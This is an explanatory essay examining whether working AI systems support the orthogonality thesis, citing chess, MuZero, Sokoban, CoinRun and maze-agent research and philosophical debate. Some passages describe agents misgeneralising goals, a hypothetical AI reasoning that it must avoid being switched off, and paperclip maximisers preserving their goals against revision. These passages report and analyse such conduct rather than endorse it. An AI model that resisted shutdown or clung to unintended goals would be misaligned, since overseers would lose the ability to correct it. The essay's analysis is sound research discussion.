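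Different problems can lead to the same policy. Training could have produced the corridor policy that always goes right even if cell 1 had contained a trapdoor, or if the engineer had rewarded every step to the right instead of arrival in cell 5. Nobody could tell from the policy which corridor or reward it came from. An engineer who now wants to send the agent to cell 1 needs to know whether there is a trapdoor there, and can't learn that from the policy. A large network may happen to contain more information than its task requires, but training on one reward doesn't guarantee it.

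### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to put as much of a chess engine's skill as possible into one network. They collected positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the estimate from a text description of the position and the move. The largest version had 270 million parameters. The network divides the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 intervals and gives each a probability. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest average predicted chance of winning.

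This program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorisation can't explain its strength, because it solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in its training data.

The table compares the network with other programs. The ratings come from a tournament between the programs, so they aren't comparable with ratings against people.

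| Program | Time per move (milliseconds) | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 57 | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 4.5 | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 293 | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network only | 4.3 | 2292 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 116 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 1,525 | 2711 |

Search makes Leela 27 times slower and adds 566 rating points, so Leela with search should score about 96 per cent against its policy network alone. The policy network is therefore strong, but it hasn't learned everything that search provides. Later networks may learn more. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a design from the Leela project that, according to Ruoss and colleagues, plays better than their own networks of similar size and needs less computation.

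Amortisation saves computation overall only if the objective stays the same for long enough. Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days on a single processor to produce the training estimates. The finished network saves about 1.5 seconds per move compared with Stockfish at the same setting, so it would have to choose about 520 million moves to make up for the labelling time alone. Reversing the winning condition would mean replacing all 15.3 billion estimates, and Stockfish would first need a new way to evaluate positions.

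The training labels can also leave out things that matter under the original objective. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves it will take, but the researchers recorded every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so the network was not trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. In winning positions it could switch from one plan to another and never finish the game. To prevent this, the researchers used Stockfish's choice of move when the network and Stockfish both rated the top five moves above 99 per cent, so search contributed a little to the program's rating.

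### What planning adds after training

MuZero plans both during training and afterwards. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured the contribution of each separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, small-board Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They scored each version of MuZero from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for the full system.

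| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both, but not after training | 90.3 |
| For both, and after training | 100 |

By the end of training, the policy retained most of the benefit of planning even without search at test time. Test-time search was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. Because a planner uses computation and often adds little, developers have a good reason to leave it out of a finished system. But the reward never changed in these experiments, and a planner might matter much more if the reward did change.

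Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's preferences. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used a perfect simulator and the value function was its only learned part. In Sokoban, trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than following the policy without any search. The researchers suggest that the value estimates were poor for actions the policy rarely took. After the objective is swapped, the old value function may therefore be outdated and also unreliable for the unusual actions that the new objective requires.

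### Plans inside a policy

A policy network has no separate planner, but it may still work out future moves while choosing the present one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in Leela's policy network, with external search switched off. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White then checkmates with a rook on a different square.

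Leela's network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates it layer by layer. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it. They copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the probability of the correct first move fell. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering that probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the effect was equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

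Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from that later square back to the square of the first move. They set the single number that controls this connection to zero and left about 1.5 million others unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple classifier could read the player's second move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

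This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves in difficult positions. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary games, or whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though both depend heavily on the position.

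Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move that Leela's network favoured at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one, usually quieter and safer. The interventions that Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions. Shifting the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats led it to solve 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

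The training objective didn't cause these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct moves 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The network seems to have learned to prefer safe play because safe play usually wins, and this preference can override a win it has calculated. A new winning condition wouldn't remove the preference, because the preference is stored in the same weights as the calculation.

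An internal plan is easier to see in Sokoban, where the agent must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so an early mistake can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a type of network that learns the game without a world model or a search procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from the network's activations which way the agent would next push a box off each square. The predictions together traced routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when they were blocked. By changing the activations, the researchers could make the agent form and follow a different plan.

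Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a more precise edit on hard levels. It changed a box's direction as requested 49.3 per cent of the time. In 82.5 per cent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. They found no sign that the network assigns values to several plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence that it doesn't search.

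*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) located the plan in 59 of the network's 96 channels, which are grids of activations that match the game board. Erasing what these 59 carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The paper also identified weights that extend a route by one square at a time. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 helped the network solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels.

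These edits changed the plan or improved the skill, but not the objective. In the 2024 experiments, the edits seemed to work only when the new push wouldn't obviously trap a box. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and carried it out. So a policy can contain a plan that people can read and edit without containing an equally accessible setting for its objective.

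### When the policy learns a different aim

A policy may pursue a different objective from the one in its reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, of 10, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

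The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran, jumped and dodged its way to the end of these new levels but often missed the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where a policy's skill carries over to a new situation but the policy pursues an aim its designers didn't intend.

In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. A policy that aimed for the coin would earn the same reward as one that aimed for the end, so the reward didn't favor either aim. The reward function was correct, and the failure came from the levels chosen for training. Moving the coin left the reward function unchanged but showed which aim the policy had learned.

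More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In a replication that Shah, Varma and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also cope with coins elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) claims a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning, without reward, in levels where the coin has moved. Designers must make all three changes while building the system, and the first two also require them to notice in advance which aims the training levels do not distinguish.

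A policy can have more than one aim. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, including one agent whose cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right during training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this agent on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right-hand corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, and in many of the others it headed for the corner. The researchers could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three measurements of distance. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line to the point where the routes split, even if the walking distance was the same.

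### Redirecting a finished policy

Mini and colleagues could often redirect the same maze agent without retraining it. A layer about halfway through the agent's network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, they found that high values marked the position of the cheese. They then set a single activation in one of the 11, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value at a different position. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese.

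To measure this control, they calculated the typical probability of each correct step along the direct route to a chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These probabilities apply to single steps, so they aren't success rates. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete it without a wrong move only 2.6 per cent of the time, although it could still recover from a wrong move and arrive later. Putting cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

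Control was weaker in larger mazes and for squares far from the usual route to the top right. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the corner worked when added but not when subtracted.

All the successful edits used signals that already guided the agent towards the cheese or the corner. These edits could give the agent a new destination, much as changing the input to a conditioned policy can, but none gave it a new kind of objective, such as visiting two places in order.

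### Why varied goals require a world model

An agent that can pursue many goals can't discard as much information as the corridor policy does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent does well on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, an observer can recover an accurate world model from its choices. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while this proof derives a world model from a policy and its goals.

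The theorem assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process with a limited number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can observe the full state and get from any state to any other. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. It needn't be perfect, but for every goal in the set it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is the largest shortfall allowed.

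In the proof, a tester offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the corridor is slippery, so a step right from cell 3 succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. The tester gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can first stay still and then succeed in at most k of its next ten attempts to step right from cell 3. Or it can first step left and then succeed in more than k of ten such attempts. The agent's first move shows which outcome it is betting on.

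If k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is about 65 per cent, so stepping left is best. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is about 62 per cent, so staying still is best. The tester doesn't know the true probability, but sees a perfect agent switch when k goes from 6 to 7, which happens only if each step succeeds between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range would narrow to between 69.4 and 70.4 per cent. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise, but longer goals still improve it. By repeating the test for every state, action and result, the tester can recover the whole world model.

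This argument doesn't apply to an agent trained for one goal. If the agent only has to reach cell 5, "right" is the best action whether steps succeed 10 or 90 per cent of the time, so an observer can't infer the probability from its choices. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent with many goals if they all concern only the next step. For "be in cell 4 after one move", the agent only needs to know that moving right is more likely to work than the alternatives, not how likely it is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state.

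The proof is about what can be inferred from an agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the network has a separate world model or uses one to plan. It also applies only to agents that succeed at long and varied goals, and the goal-conditioned networks in OGBench often failed to reach distant goals. For an agent that meets the conditions, though, the proof suggests a way to change its objective without retraining it. An engineer could recover the world model by testing the agent's choices, then give that model to a planner with a new reward function. This would be practical in a five-cell corridor but hopeless in a game as large as chess, because the number of tests grows with the number of states, actions and results.

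## Do working systems support the orthogonality thesis?

Working systems are good evidence for the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents could exist. They are weaker evidence that a general intelligence could keep any goal it started with, and they say very little about which goals future AI systems will have. The argument from working systems to the thesis has four steps:

1. Some working systems stay competent when somebody replaces their objective.
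2. In those systems, the parts that provide the competence work in the same way for many different objectives.
3. Much more capable and general agents could have the same structure.
4. So very capable agents could have very different final goals.

Steps 1 and 2 are well supported. A classical planner can plan different towers from one domain file, and PLDM's learned model could guide a dot towards a position, or away from it when the objective was reversed. Step 3 is an extrapolation, and most of the dispute is about whether it holds.

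An objective that somebody types in also differs from a final goal, which an agent has for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses an informal test by which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a blocks-world planner has the goal of building the tower ABC, and editing one line gives it the goal of building ACB. Anyone who thinks a goal requires feelings will reject the test, but a machine that reliably brings about an outcome affects the world in the same way whether or not it has feelings.

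### What Armstrong and Yudkowsky claim

Armstrong defends the thesis with exceptions much like Bostrom's, for goals that are too complex to handle or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but could not run on any real computer.

For AI systems that people could build, he notes that the thesis would be trivially true if each system had a separate utility function, since a programmer could substitute another. But neural networks and human beings have no such part, so he also looks for ways to combine agents. For example, people will do almost anything at gunpoint. An engineer could similarly direct the skill of an agent that values its own survival towards some goal G by adding a simple monitor that erases the agent if it makes no progress towards G.

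His argument about superhuman AI uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle about the consequences of each option and choose the one that best served G, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore explain why nobody could build an Oracle or put a superintelligence's predictions to a new use.

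Model-predictive control already has the layout in Armstrong's argument, with the world model as the Oracle and the cost function supplying the goal G. But a learned model can be a poor Oracle for a new goal, because training may not require it to predict everything that goal depends on. MuZero's model, for example, only has to predict what matters for the reward it was trained on. A superintelligence trained on one reward might have similar gaps. The proof that general agents contain world models supports Armstrong's argument, but only for agents that already do well at varied, multi-step goals.

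Yudkowsky appeals to mathematical specifications of agents. By early 2017, these included agents that could modify themselves without changing their goals, although their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. He argues that anyone who expects every AI to end up valuing all sapient life must believe that engineers could make such designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips. Classical planners make that limit less plausible, at least for simple goals.

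In a discussion below his article, Yudkowsky suggests that the paperclip maximiser must be about 95 per cent as efficient as any other agent with the same resources. This is close to a standard for how much performance a system should retain when its objective changes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that near-certainty about the orthogonality thesis is unjustified. He argues that useful algorithms might, for example, naturally optimise sensory signals and need constant extra effort to serve any other goal.

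Christiano doesn't think a small loss of efficiency would be disastrous. In his toy model, where luck often changes a project's productivity by a factor of two, a project with a 5 per cent disadvantage has about a 48 per cent chance of beating its rival. Few experiments with working systems are precise enough to detect a loss that small. The forward-backward agent performed worse than specialists, but it used one network for many rewards, and an agent built for a single unusual goal might lose less.

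### Is separability too expensive?

A system ready for any goal has to store information it doesn't need for its current one, and it can't rely on shortcuts that work for only one task. Amortisation avoids both problems, so critics of the thesis conclude that the goals of capable AI systems will be only partly separable from their planners.

This is a convincing prediction about engineering, but the thesis requires only that, for each goal, some capable agent could pursue it, not that one agent could switch among all goals. The corridor's two fixed policies, one for each end, together meet this requirement, although neither can change its objective. The drawback of flexibility also applies only to flexible systems. A network trained solely to make paperclips could use as many shortcuts as one trained solely to cure diseases.

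Build-time swaps, such as retraining AlphaZero for variants of chess, therefore count as evidence too. The Hex network's failure at Misère Hex isn't a counterexample, because a network of the same design could learn that game. Run-time swaps are more direct evidence, because they change the objective while keeping the skill fixed.

This defence makes the thesis easier to support but less useful for predicting what a particular AI will do. Suppose somebody argues that a simple AI with a silly goal will become superintelligent and still have that goal. The existence of some superintelligent agent with the same goal isn't enough to show this. The argument also needs a premise about whether and how this AI's goal will change as it becomes more capable.

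### Can the argument extend to general intelligence?

Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Getting better at chess clearly doesn't give a program charitable goals, but this is weak evidence about an agent that understands what hunger is, because a chess program has no representation of hunger. The same problem affects most of the narrow systems that support step 1.

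One reason to extend the argument to more powerful systems is that planning has the same form at every scale. A planner predicts outcomes and ranks them, whether they are towers of blocks or national economies, and it can use many different rankings. More powerful planners could therefore probably accept many goals too. This supports the orthogonality thesis less if general intelligence depends mainly on something other than planning.

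Experiments could provide better support for the extrapolation. Researchers could take agents at several levels of general ability, build or instruct each to pursue very different objectives, and check whether the differences in competence between objectives grew with ability. If they didn't, that would be some evidence for the extrapolation. Language-model agents would be good subjects because they are the most general systems available. Their refusals don't show that intelligence itself rules out any goals, because developers train them to refuse.

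A harder problem is that nearly all the successful swaps used objectives that a program could measure. Armstrong also assumes a measurable goal when he discusses AIXI. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems, perhaps because developers can properly supervise only goals defined by sensory data. Such a limit might exclude goals that are good for people.

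Armstrong defines "incompleteness" as the claim that no superintelligence people design could have certain large categories of goals. He admits his arguments work less well against it than against "convergence", the claim that all such systems would end up with one of a few goals. Evidence from working systems has the same weakness. It counts against convergence, but it can't show that an AI could pursue human flourishing, which nobody knows how to score, as easily as it could pursue making paperclips.

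### Do minds divide into beliefs and values?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that some parts of a mind are "oblique", meaning that they change as the agent becomes more intelligent but don't converge on one answer. She thinks minds don't usually divide into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. She rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the view that all highly intelligent agents end up with the same goals.

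One of her arguments is that consistent preferences require intelligence. A weak agent can't calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, while a strong one has reason to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models make choices that fit a single ranking more closely, which is consistent with her argument. However, many different rankings are equally free of contradictions, so the pressure towards consistency still leaves a wide choice of goals.

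Taylor also points out that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two agents are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The second thinks rain is more likely but cares half as much about what happens when it rains:

| | Chance of rain | Value with umbrella (rain / dry) | Value without (rain / dry) | Expected value with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
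| First agent | 1/2 | 6 / 4 | 0 / 8 | 5 / 4 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 8 | 3.33 / 2.67 |

Both of the second agent's expected values are two-thirds of the first's, so the two agents make the same choice. The same adjustment works for any set of actions. Nobody could tell these agents apart by their choices, which is a serious problem when trying to identify a trained network's values. It matters less for a classical planner, whose world model and goal are in separate files that people can read.

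Taylor's argument about concepts applies even to planners. More intelligent agents tend to replace their picture of the world with a more accurate one, but their goals are still expressed in terms of the old picture. If an engineer replaced a blocks-world domain file with one that described only atoms, "A is on B" would mean nothing until somebody translated it. Taylor doubts that a fully satisfactory translation method exists. If she is right, a goal can't always stay the same while the world model improves.

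In the comments on Taylor's essay, one reader argues that the weak thesis still holds despite her arguments. The reader says that for any coherent utility function that uses concepts close to reality, some path of learning should lead to a highly intelligent agent with that function. Taylor also says that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. Her arguments therefore count more against the claim that every goal is equally natural for every level of intelligence than against the weak thesis.

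*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection, that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. MuZero's reward shapes its model in a similar way. But PLDM learned a useful model from recordings without any rewards, so learning doesn't always depend on the learner's needs.

### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

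Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general ability like a person's, only greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

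Müller and Cannon therefore don't object to the idea of a planner that accepts any goal. They doubt that a generally intelligent system would work this way, because they expect it to reflect on its goals and sometimes revise them, as people do. A purely instrumental Go program would never consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI capable of that thought couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

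Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could consider such an idea without accepting it. To decide whether another goal is better, it needs a standard, and that standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its own.

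In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if a paperclip maximiser changes its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The maximiser then gets more paperclips by giving up its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats cases like this as counterexamples to the claim that almost any level of intelligence and goal are compatible in every environment. They don't refute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

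Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because he assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and every agent that knew them had to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. He also considers that agents that revise their goals might end up at one of several stable goals, which would leave designers a limited choice.

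Existing planners can't settle this dispute. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one participant offers AIXI-tl as an example of a superintelligent agent with a stable goal. Another replies that AIXI isn't a relevant example because it can't reason about its goals. A classical planner also keeps its goal only because it can't reason about it. People are better evidence, as a third participant suggests, because they can reflect on their goals and still pursue very different ones for many years. But even the most intelligent people may be far below the level of intelligence at which Müller and Cannon's question matters most.

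### Possible goals and likely goals

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers who defend the claim that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal, then argue as if they had shown that a hostile AI was likely. The name may contribute to the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". A route finder that accepts a million destinations shows that one planner can work with many goals, but not which goals an AI is likely to have.

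Armstrong similarly argues that the first human-level AI systems will come from particular teams, which will use particular methods and probably aim at a small part of the space of possible goals. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also interprets the thesis as denying such a guarantee, and so needs other premises to argue that advanced AI is dangerous.

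Yudkowsky's page describes a more informative claim, which it calls "implementation dependence." The claim is that the methods people could actually use are varied enough to produce both AI systems that share human values and systems that don't. The GPT-2 accident, in which one flipped sign reversed the result of training, is a small example.

Even this doesn't show how often training will go wrong, or what a system will pursue when it does. The orthogonality thesis allows either aim the CoinRun agent could have learned, and Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out which one it had learned.
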